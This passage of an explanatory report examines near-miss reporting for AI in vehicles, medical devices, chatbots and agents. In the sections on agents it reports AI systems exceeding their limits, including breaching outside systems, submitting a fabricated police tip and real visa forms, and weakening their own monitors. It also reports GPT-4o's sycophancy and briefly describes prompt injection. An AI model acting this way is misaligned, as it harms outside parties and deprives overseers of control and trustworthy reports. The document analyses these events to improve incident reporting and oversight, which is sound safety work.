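A rate also describes a particular version of the software. If a carmaker retrains its vision model after 2 million miles, the retraining may fix the fault that caused most of the 40 near misses and introduce a different fault.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that only tests of a given version can support a claim about that version's reliability. Engineers can fit a trend to the failures of successive versions, but one version can be worse than the last even while the trend improves. The paper also says that reusing data from earlier versions of learned components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what an update has left unchanged.

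If every update reset the count of miles, a company that updates its cars every month would never accumulate much evidence. Counting all the old miles as if nothing had changed would be worse, because it could hide a dangerous update. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to give the old miles partial weight. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an analyst states how likely every possible accident rate is before seeing the data, then updates those probabilities. Few engineers can justify such a detailed statement. In the conservative version, they state only what they can defend, and the analyst assumes the worst about the rest.

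Suppose that engineers are 80% sure, from the car's design and earlier tests, that it has at most one accident every 10 million miles. They want to claim at most one per million. The analyst places the 80% at exactly one per 10 million and the remaining 20% just above one per million, where unsafe cars are hardest to tell from safe ones. The chance of driving 2 million miles without an accident is 82% in the first case and 14% in the second. After such a drive, confidence in the claim is at least

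0.8 × 0.82 / (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.14) = 96%.

The company then updates the software. If the engineers are 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, they can be at least 96% + 90% − 100% = 86% confident in the same claim before the new version has driven a mile. This minimum holds however the two beliefs are related. If they discarded the old miles and relied only on the design argument, their confidence would return to 80%, and they would need another 2 million accident-free miles to get back to 96%.

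Published methods are more elaborate than the example above. For a car that moves to a different but related operating environment, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines evidence from the new environment with weighted evidence from the old one, and allows for doubt about whether the new environment is no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar work on vehicles that have themselves changed. The example also treats each mile as independent, although a car may drive the same road every day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian methods to cases where that assumption may be false.

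The 90% may be easy to justify if an update changes only the wording on the driver's screen. It is harder to justify if the company has retrained the vision model. The objection in the safety-case paper still applies then, because better results on the known failures do not show that the model has kept its other abilities. A regulator can challenge the 90% because it is explicit in the calculation, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

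A company can also release a system in stages and predict its safety only for a limited period ahead, an approach called confidence bootstrapping. If engineers start with no reason to favour any accident rate over another, the chance of driving the next *m* miles without an accident after *n* accident-free miles is about *n*/(*n* + *m*). After 2 million accident-free miles, the chance is 91% for the next 200,000 miles but only 50% for the next 2 million. Keeping the first stage small puts fewer people at risk while the evidence is weakest.

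Near misses are particularly useful in that first stage. At the old rate of 20 per million miles, the new version should have about four near misses in its first 200,000 miles. If the rate has not changed, the chance of 10 or more is less than 1%, provided that the events are independent and that detection, reporting and driving conditions have stayed the same. The expected number of accidents over that distance is at most 0.04, so there would almost certainly be none yet. The company can pause the release after 10 near misses without knowing the probability that a near miss becomes an accident. But it needs to check that test drivers are not just intervening sooner because they know the software is new.

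## What do existing reports on AI in vehicles and medicine contain, and what do they miss?

A carmaker that counts its own near misses knows how far its cars drove and which software version they were running, but regulators and researchers usually know neither. They rely on mandatory company reports, voluntary reports from individuals, and press stories. Most collections built from these sources began as records of crashes, injuries or broken equipment, and they include a near miss only if it also fits one of those categories.

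### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its current rules, in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and cover two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver must pay attention throughout.

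The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if it switched itself off just before impact. What the company must report depends on the damage and the kind of system.

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
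| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |
| No impact | No report | No report |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash, whether from the car's data, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. The company has to report even if it has not verified the facts, and fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

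The order doesn't cover near misses because it defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If the car hits the man pushing his bicycle and bends a wheel, the carmaker must report it within five days, but it doesn't have to report anything if the driver brakes in time, even though the fault in the vision software is the same. An automated car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for instance if it swerves and another driver hits a barrier, but there must still be a physical impact.

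The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. NHTSA says the changes keep the safety benefits of reporting and reduce unnecessary work, which seems fair for most minor rear-end collisions. But if a robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it, causing $600 of damage, the company no longer has to report the collision, even though a series of them would be good evidence that the robotaxis brake when they shouldn't. California's rules for test vehicles would require a record of the hard braking itself, at least on faster roads.

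### What the crash data show

Tesla's robotaxis show what an outsider can learn from these reports. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counts 14 crashes between the service's launch in June 2025 and January 2026. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which its publisher produced with AI and then edited, gives a later total of 43 reports, up from 22 in July 2026. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour, and none of the crashes happened on a highway.

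Some of these reports reveal little about the software. In one, a pickup truck ran into the back of a stationary robotaxi. In a more worrying one, a robotaxi carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the kerb. It was moving at no more than 3 miles per hour and nobody was hurt, but someone could have been on the sidewalk. This was close to a near miss for pedestrians, and the public can read about it only because it also counted as a crash.

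NHTSA does not collect the number of vehicles or the miles they drive, so the rise from 14 to 43 reports does not show that the cars became more dangerous. Tesla has published a figure of zero injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. But dividing the 43 reports by that distance would give a meaningless rate, because the reports go back to 2025 and include crashes with a safety monitor on board, while the distance excludes miles driven with a monitor.

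The counts are also unreliable for comparing companies, because carmakers with better monitoring learn of more crashes and so look worse. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, explains that some cars send detailed crash data to their manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. This affects Level 2 systems most, since they are mostly in privately owned cars. Suppose two carmakers' Level 2 systems are each on during 100 crashes in which an airbag deploys. If one carmaker receives data from every car and the other hears from 30 owners, the first will report more than three times as many crashes.

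The same model of car can also appear in two files. Of the eight crashes involving Tesla's Cybercab, AutoGuide found four in the file for automated driving systems. The other four were in the Level 2 file because they involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers. Companies don't have to report minor damage in Level 2 crashes, so the two groups of four are not comparable. NHTSA says that companies sometimes put a system in the wrong category under earlier versions of the order, and it is working with them to correct this.

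#### What companies can withhold

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of what happened. An outsider would most need these three items to judge whether a learned component was at fault. According to AutoGuide, Tesla withheld the written accounts of all four Level 2 Cybercab crashes, including a 53-mile-per-hour collision on a Philadelphia highway.

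The same problem affects fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal filings list three more deadly crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was on, and questions how much the public can learn from redacted records. The system may not have caused these crashes, since the driver may have overridden it or another car may have been to blame. NHTSA receives the full reports, so confidentiality limits outside researchers and other carmakers more than the regulator. This matters because other carmakers' systems might have the same fault. Aviation set up its reporting systems so that one airline could learn from another's near misses.

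### How near misses on the road come to light

NHTSA can investigate events that don't involve a crash, and the order expressly preserves that power, but the agency often learns of these events by chance. CBS News reports that NHTSA contacted Tesla a few weeks after its robotaxi service opened because videos showed the cars driving on the wrong side of the road and braking erratically.

In October 2026 NHTSA began to assess a petition about Tesla robotaxis that allegedly exceed the speed limit in active school zones. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The evidence was one complaint and three social media videos, for a fleet of about 1,000 cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency is also checking whether Waymo, another robotaxi company, has fixed a fault that led its cars to pass stopped school buses, and that the fault had caused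 no reported collisions.

In all of these cases, the cars broke rules that any bystander knows, and a bystander could film them doing it. If a car's software loses track of a pedestrian for half a second and then finds her again, there is nothing to film. Public complaints therefore help identify bad driving, but they reveal almost none of the perception lapses that have not yet affected the driving.

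European rules cover more than crashes. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, as adopted, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities, including some that did not end in a collision. The UN forum that sets vehicle rules likewise treats in-service monitoring as part of assessing an automated vehicle, alongside audits and road tests. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and publish a report every year. The Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents to reduce risk, not to assign blame, much as accident investigators do in aviation. As written, all three approaches can capture near misses that the US order does not cover, but how many they capture will depend on what manufacturers notice and choose to classify as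 safety-relevant.

### Reports on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that contain learned components. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. These malfunctions include some near misses, so the FDA's rule is broader than NHTSA's. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which also includes voluntary reports from doctors and patients.

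*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. The researchers started from a list of 508 such devices, searched for reports between 2015 and October 2021, and confirmed from official documents or marketing material that each device used machine learning. Two of them classified every report by its consequences and main cause.

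They classed 43 reports (16%) as harm and only 11 (4%) as near misses, such as when a user noticed a miscalculated dose of insulin or radiation and stopped it. But they counted an event as a near miss only if someone intervened. They classed another 175 reports (66%) as "hazards", meaning problems that could have done harm in other circumstances, such as a scanner arm that moved without a command. If that arm narrowly missed a patient standing beside it, the event was a near miss by this report's definition. The share of near misses under that definition is therefore probably above 4%, though the published categories do not show by how much.

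The researchers traced 25 of the 266 reports (9%) mainly to the algorithm. The most common cause, at 82%, was trouble getting data into the device, and most of those reports described mechanical or electrical failures, such as problems with motors, cables or broken parts. One model of breast scanner accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

Only 18 reports were about mistakes in how people used the devices, but 10 of those involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about the devices themselves. In five cases, people having a heart attack checked a home heart monitor and it displayed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, so the manufacturer blamed the users. One of them delayed going to hospital because of the result. The algorithm may have been right every time, so an investigator who looked only for wrong outputs might have missed the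 danger.

#### A larger and more lopsided sample

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A machine that identifies microbes in patient samples accounts for 319 of the reports and a blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app for 275, together 63% of the total. The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in its own table the four most-reported product types account for only 82%.

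These totals do not show that the two products are especially dangerous, since their makers may sell more of them or report more carefully. The totals also do not measure severity. Two reports concerned a hospital system that failed to send emergency alerts about patients' heart monitors to the right people, which could easily be more serious than dozens of wrong glucose readings.

Readers often cannot tell from a report whether the AI was at fault. Babic and colleagues could not judge how dangerous most of the misidentified microbes were, or whether the learned part of the machine was responsible. Many of the glucose reports described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. In another report, a heart scan missed a serious problem and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed it as an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. The database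 records two deaths, and in both cases the family told the company that the device was not involved.

The reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 reports includes the location of the event, 32% lack its date, and 30% lack the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% lack a date and 13% lack an occupation. Location matters more for a learned component than for a hip implant, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients, as Epic's sepsis model did.

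Researchers outside the United States have similar trouble. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several regulators' databases, which have no codes for AI devices. The researchers had to adapt each search by hand, and the language-processing software they tried was not accurate enough to automate the work.

#### Failures that no single report can show

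Babic and colleagues identify a deeper problem that better forms would not solve. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out not to have it. Nobody can call that a malfunction, because the model also gave her a 20% chance of not having it. Now suppose the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. The model is badly wrong, but none of the 70 cases without the disease is, by itself, a malfunction that a doctor could report.

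The same applies to a model that works worse for one group of patients, or slowly gets worse as a hospital's patients change. Each error looks like an ordinary miss. The Michigan team found the weakness in Epic's first sepsis model only by comparing its alerts with the outcomes of many patients, and individual reports probably could not have revealed it. Doctors may also ignore a model they find useless, and the manufacturer does not hear about that either.

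Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have retrained a model or hospitals have started to use it in new conditions. The update would also cover checks on whether similar patients get similar results. These updates would give the FDA evidence about whole groups of patients, which MAUDE was never designed to collect. The FDA would still depend on manufacturers to look for changes.

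### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls show which faults a manufacturer or regulator considered serious enough to correct. A recall can mean a software fix or a new warning, as well as a withdrawal from sale. Two studies have matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
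| How soon | 43% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median 458 days after approval |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events among the 60 devices, some of which had several. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. The share of recalls in the first year was about twice the rate for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route, which does not require manufacturers to test a device on patients first. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

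*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the raw numbers. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The link was much less certain after adjustment for other features of the devices. The two studies cover largely the same devices, so the second is more a reanalysis than an independent confirmation.

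Ren and colleagues also looked for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. They found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Either the manufacturers found those faults in some other way, or the reports existed under names that the search did not match.

Reports are still a useful signal when they exist. Of the 36 devices that appeared only in MAUDE, six (17%) had a recall, compared with 22 of the 826 devices (3%) that appeared in neither source. The reports did not necessarily lead to the recalls, because some may have arrived afterwards, and devices with moving parts and many users probably have more reports and more recalls. The European notices are weaker evidence of an early warning, because manufacturers issue them to announce corrective actions they have already decided on.

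Recall counts also miss many corrections because they exclude software updates that the manufacturer does not label as recalls. Lee and colleagues left out such updates. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received a software-version update, though an update may fix a dangerous fault or only change a menu.

### A channel for errors that someone caught

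In August 2026, the US patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced that its Problem Reporting Network would accept reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972. Reporting is free, voluntary and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they find a safety risk, they can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

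ECRI's new channel fills two gaps in MAUDE. Staff can report an error that someone caught before it reached a patient, even if the device did not malfunction. They can also report on any AI tool used in care, including tools that may not count as medical devices, such as chatbots and "ambient scribes" (programs that listen to an appointment and write the notes). ECRI cannot require anyone to report, so the channel's value will depend on how many busy clinicians use it. It is too new to judge by its results.

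To show the need for it, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% said they had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

These percentages represent only about 38 and 11 people. Even with a random sample, the 31% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and ECRI's announcement does not say how it chose the respondents. People who had seen an AI error may have been more willing to answer. The survey also can't be used to estimate how often the tools fail, because it counts someone who saw one wrong answer in a year the same as someone who sees them daily.

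Although most respondents have jobs that involve knowing about errors, 35% were unsure whether they had encountered an AI error. Some may have little contact with AI, but we would also expect this uncertainty if wrong outputs look like right ones.

### Collections built from the press

Two public collections cover all kinds of AI, including AI in cars and medical tools. In the AI Incident Database, editors link each incident to published reports, mainly news stories and official statements. The OECD's monitor uses software to find news articles and group those about the same event. Both collections also accept events that did no harm.

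In practice the press decides what goes in. Five reports that the AI Incident Database added in September 2026 give an idea of the mix:

- two police officers who used a network of number-plate readers to follow women they knew
- a man whom police arrested over AI-made sexual images of women
- a knife attack on three children, which the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT
- an AI scribe that added a false claim of drug use to a patient's medical record.

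Someone had already been harmed in every case, and four of the cases became public through the police or the courts. In those four, the technology seems to have done what its user wanted, so only the scribe's mistake is clearly a wrong output. Stories can also be slow to enter the database. One of the two police stories appeared in October 2022, almost four years before the database added it.

The press leaves out mistakes that are caught before they do harm. The scribe's mistake became news because the false claim stayed in the record and distressed the patient, who told a journalist. If her doctor had read the draft and deleted the sentence, the press would not have reported it. That near miss would have been just as useful to the scribe's developer, and a hospital could have reported it to ECRI, but neither public collection would contain it.

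This kind of selection can reverse the true proportions. Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as harm events, but journalists report one harm event in 10 and only one near miss in 10,000. Out of 1,000 harm events and 100,000 near misses, the press would report 100 harm events and 10 near misses, and a reader of the collection would conclude that near misses are rare.

Press coverage also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. After a well-known accident, reporters look for similar cases, and the number of entries in the public collections rises even if the systems fail no more often. These collections are good for learning what kinds of harm have happened, including at companies and in countries where no regulator requires reports, but they are a poor source for trends and a worse one for near misses.

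The table compares the main collections. None of them records exposure, so no single collection is enough to calculate how often a system fails.

| Collection | Who reports | Near misses included? | Exposure known? | Model version recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash reports | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | No | No | Yes, but companies can ask to keep it confidential |
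| FDA's MAUDE database | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must; others may | Only malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury, plus voluntary reports | No | Not consistently |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Clinicians and healthcare organisations, voluntarily | Yes | No | Depends on the reporter |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from news and official statements | Yes in principle, but few reach the press | No | Only if the published story gives it |
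| OECD monitor | Software that collects news articles | Yes, as "hazards", if the press covers them | No | Only if the published story gives it |

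## How does near-miss reporting work for general-purpose models and agents?

The public collections contain little about ordinary chatbot use, so outsiders learn about chatbot failures in everyday use mainly from the companies that run them. These companies get plenty of in-service feedback, because users can rate an answer with one click. In two cases in 2025, users noticed faults that the developers' tests had missed.

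### Two faults that users noticed first

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon noticed sudden, exaggerated flattery, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) describes. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Unlike praise for a bad poem, encouraging someone to act on a dangerous impulse can be a near miss or worse.

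The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on prepared test questions, including those that tested its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

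OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so an A/B test that measures their approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy. Developers who train on user feedback need other evidence to check the result.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

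Later that year, Anthropic took longer to correct three bugs in the software that runs its Claude models. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to complain about worse answers in early August, but the company did not open the investigation that found the bugs until late August.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Poorer answers | Fix released on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
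| A wrong setting made unsuitable words more likely | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | 2 September |
| A bug sometimes discarded the most likely next word | 25–26 August | The same request could succeed once and fail the next time | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

Nothing in the account suggests that the models had learned anything wrong. But a language model still produces fluent text when the software around it is faulty, so ordinary bugs were as hard to notice as learned faults. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

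The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared work caused the fault to affect more requests, reaching 16% in the worst hour two days later. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too, so some users got a series of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests a day and normally receives about 5,000 complaints, give or take 500. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and 5% of those lead to an extra complaint, the total rises by only 400, which is within the normal variation. If the fault spreads to 16% of requests, it adds 8,000 complaints a day, which would be easy to notice. The company could have found the fault at 0.8% by sorting complaints by server, because the 8,000 affected requests would have produced about 440 complaints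 instead of the usual 40. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes.

Similar problems occurred in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to changes made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April, which the company reversed or fixed on 7, 10 and 20 April. Anthropic intended the second change to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it at every later turn too, so the model seemed forgetful.

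That change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic had said it was developing more sensitive evaluations, but its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online, and these reports helped much more than a thumbs-down alone would have.

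### Too many mild complaints

NASA estimated that aviation's voluntary system would receive 126,000 reports a year. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 had sent a complaint each week, OpenAI would have received 50,000 a week and passed NASA's annual estimate in less than three weeks. At five minutes each, reading a week's complaints would have taken about 4,200 hours, the full-time work of more than 100 people.

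Most of these complaints would probably be about things like tone or speed. If five of the 50,000 described a dangerous dose of medicine, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Reviewers therefore need to search for complaints about events that could realistically have led to harm, and use random samples to check what the search misses. A language model could do much of the sorting, but if it is closely related to the model that users are complaining about, it may treat that model's mistakes as correct.

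Developers shouldn't discard mild complaints, because together they can reveal a fault. In the 2025 Claude case, the increasing number and persistence of complaints led Anthropic to investigate.

### Actions by agents in 2026

When an agent acts on someone else's computer system, the people who run that system may not know that an AI was involved, whereas a person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot knows where it came from.

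TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says that between July and October 2026 four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party. The article is an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, who puts the true number above 80 by his own count. The table lists five of the events, with a dash where the accounts cited here do not give the information.

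| Event in 2026 | Date of action | Date of detection | Who detected it | Date of notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed it |
| OpenAI's agents breached the Australian Medicare portal | — | — | — | 84 days after the breach |
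| A Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 7 October |
| A Claude model submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August | — | Anthropic | By 9 October |
| Google's Gemini breached three companies | May | — | — | Google confirmed it after about four months |

The dates for the Hugging Face breach come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that soon after the breach, other developers found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The later rise in disclosures therefore partly reflects a more thorough search.

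*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip about a sighting it had made up. The website's filter, which belonged to an organisation that knew nothing about the test, marked the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it. This was a near miss because the tip could have wasted their time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

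According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude's test instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false homicide tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*). The police had no reason to connect the tip in their records with an AI. Anthropic had the test transcript, but a record is of little use until something prompts a person or a program to examine it. After finding the tip, Anthropic added another validation step to its tests.

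*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa case, in which Anthropic asked a model to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised.

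Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases it describes had minimal real-world impact and that the company notified every government agency involved. The judgement about impact is Anthropic's own, and the company withheld the names of most of the organisations, partly at their request. Outsiders can check that judgement only where an affected organisation publishes its own account, as the Philadelphia police did.

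All five events happened during training or evaluation, so they do not show how often products misbehave when customers use them. Developers sometimes test agents with reduced safeguards, which makes some failures more likely than in a finished product. But a developer can keep and read complete transcripts of its own tests, and one still took ten weeks to notice a false police report in them. Similar events in customers' private sessions may take longer to find.

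Success and failure counts from tests also don't show how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute counted unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, but the runs were not a random sample of ordinary use. Evaluators choose tasks, tools and permissions to find out what an agent might do. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it meets a tempting shortcut. If every test run includes such a shortcut but only 1 in 1,000 customer sessions does, an agent that misbehaves in 10 of 122 test runs would misbehave in about 1 in 12,200 customer sessions. The rate could also be higher than in the tests if customers gave agents longer tasks and broader permissions.

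### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST (the US national standards institute), NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

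The document defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. Those limits may define the task or protect human oversight, and they may be implicit. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

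These definitions depend on whether the operator kept control, whereas the usual definition of a near miss depends on harm. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting customer records, the event is a near miss by both definitions. If the agent gets around the check and deletes the records, but the operator restores them all from a backup before anyone needs them, the event is a control incident but still a near miss by the usual definition. The false police tip was probably a control incident too, but only because the definition includes the word "implicit", since nobody had told the model not to submit forms.

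#### Actions directed by an adversary

The definition excludes actions that an adversary directed. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. The agencies count the resulting action as instructed, so they don't treat the agent as the primary source of the problem. If an agent sends a customer file to a stranger because of a hidden instruction, the event may be a cybersecurity incident, but without such an instruction it is a control incident.

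The distinction helps developers correct the cause, because defences against hidden instructions may do nothing to stop an agent that exceeds its task unprompted. But an investigator often won't know at first which of the two happened, and the damage to the customer is the same, so developers should accept reports before the cause is known and classify them later.

Tests that go wrong because of the operator are also hard to classify. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. If an operator instructs a model to attack a simulated target that turns out to be real, the attack is not clearly "uninstructed", but the company that owns the target would still want to know about it.

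#### What to share, and with whom

National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarise the reporting practices, which apply alongside whatever the law requires.

| Recipient | What the organisation should share |
|---|---|
| Parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target | Notice of the event, with timelines and transcripts for their response teams |
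| Model developers, evaluators and infrastructure suppliers | Lessons learned |
| CISA and law enforcement | Cybersecurity incident reports required by law |
| Specialist AI centres at NIST and NSA | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses, including the unsanctioned actions and an explanation of them |
| The public | Details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The recommended practices also include keeping rejected actions and tool calls when an investigation needs them. This matters for near misses because an action that a check blocked may leave no other record. Investigators should verify the main facts with people and cross-check those facts using models from a different family.

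Each organisation currently sets its own criteria and severity scores because the agencies list a severity scale as future work. One developer may therefore report every serious blocked action while another reports only a few, which would make their totals impossible to compare. The FAA had the same problem with close encounters between aircraft.

### Outsiders affected by an agent

The TechRadar article objects that the practices leave out the organisations that agents have harmed or nearly harmed. The document is mainly for organisations that are training or evaluating agents, and none of the outside organisations the article lists was doing either when the event happened. The document says that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents, but that still leaves out a police department with a public web form.

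This criticism is only partly fair. Under the practices, developers should notify affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But outsiders can use such a channel only if they know an agent was involved, and the practices include no guidance for them on what to look for or which records to keep. Mitiga's executive has a business interest in arguing that companies need more security, but the notification dates support him.

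He says organisations typically keep access logs for 90 days. Under that policy, the Australian government would have had six days left to save its logs when OpenAI notified it, and the Philadelphia police would have had nine. The three companies that Gemini breached would have lost their logs before Google confirmed the event. A developer could reduce this problem by sending a short warning as soon as it suspects that an agent reached someone else's system, and following up with details later.

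The outsider's logs are valuable because neither the agent nor its developer wrote them. The TechRadar article notes that agents have sometimes weakened their own monitors. It also criticises the practices for recommending that developers monitor the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses. An organisation that gives each agent a separate account can see what each one did, even if the agent's own record is wrong or missing.

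### No fixed operating domain

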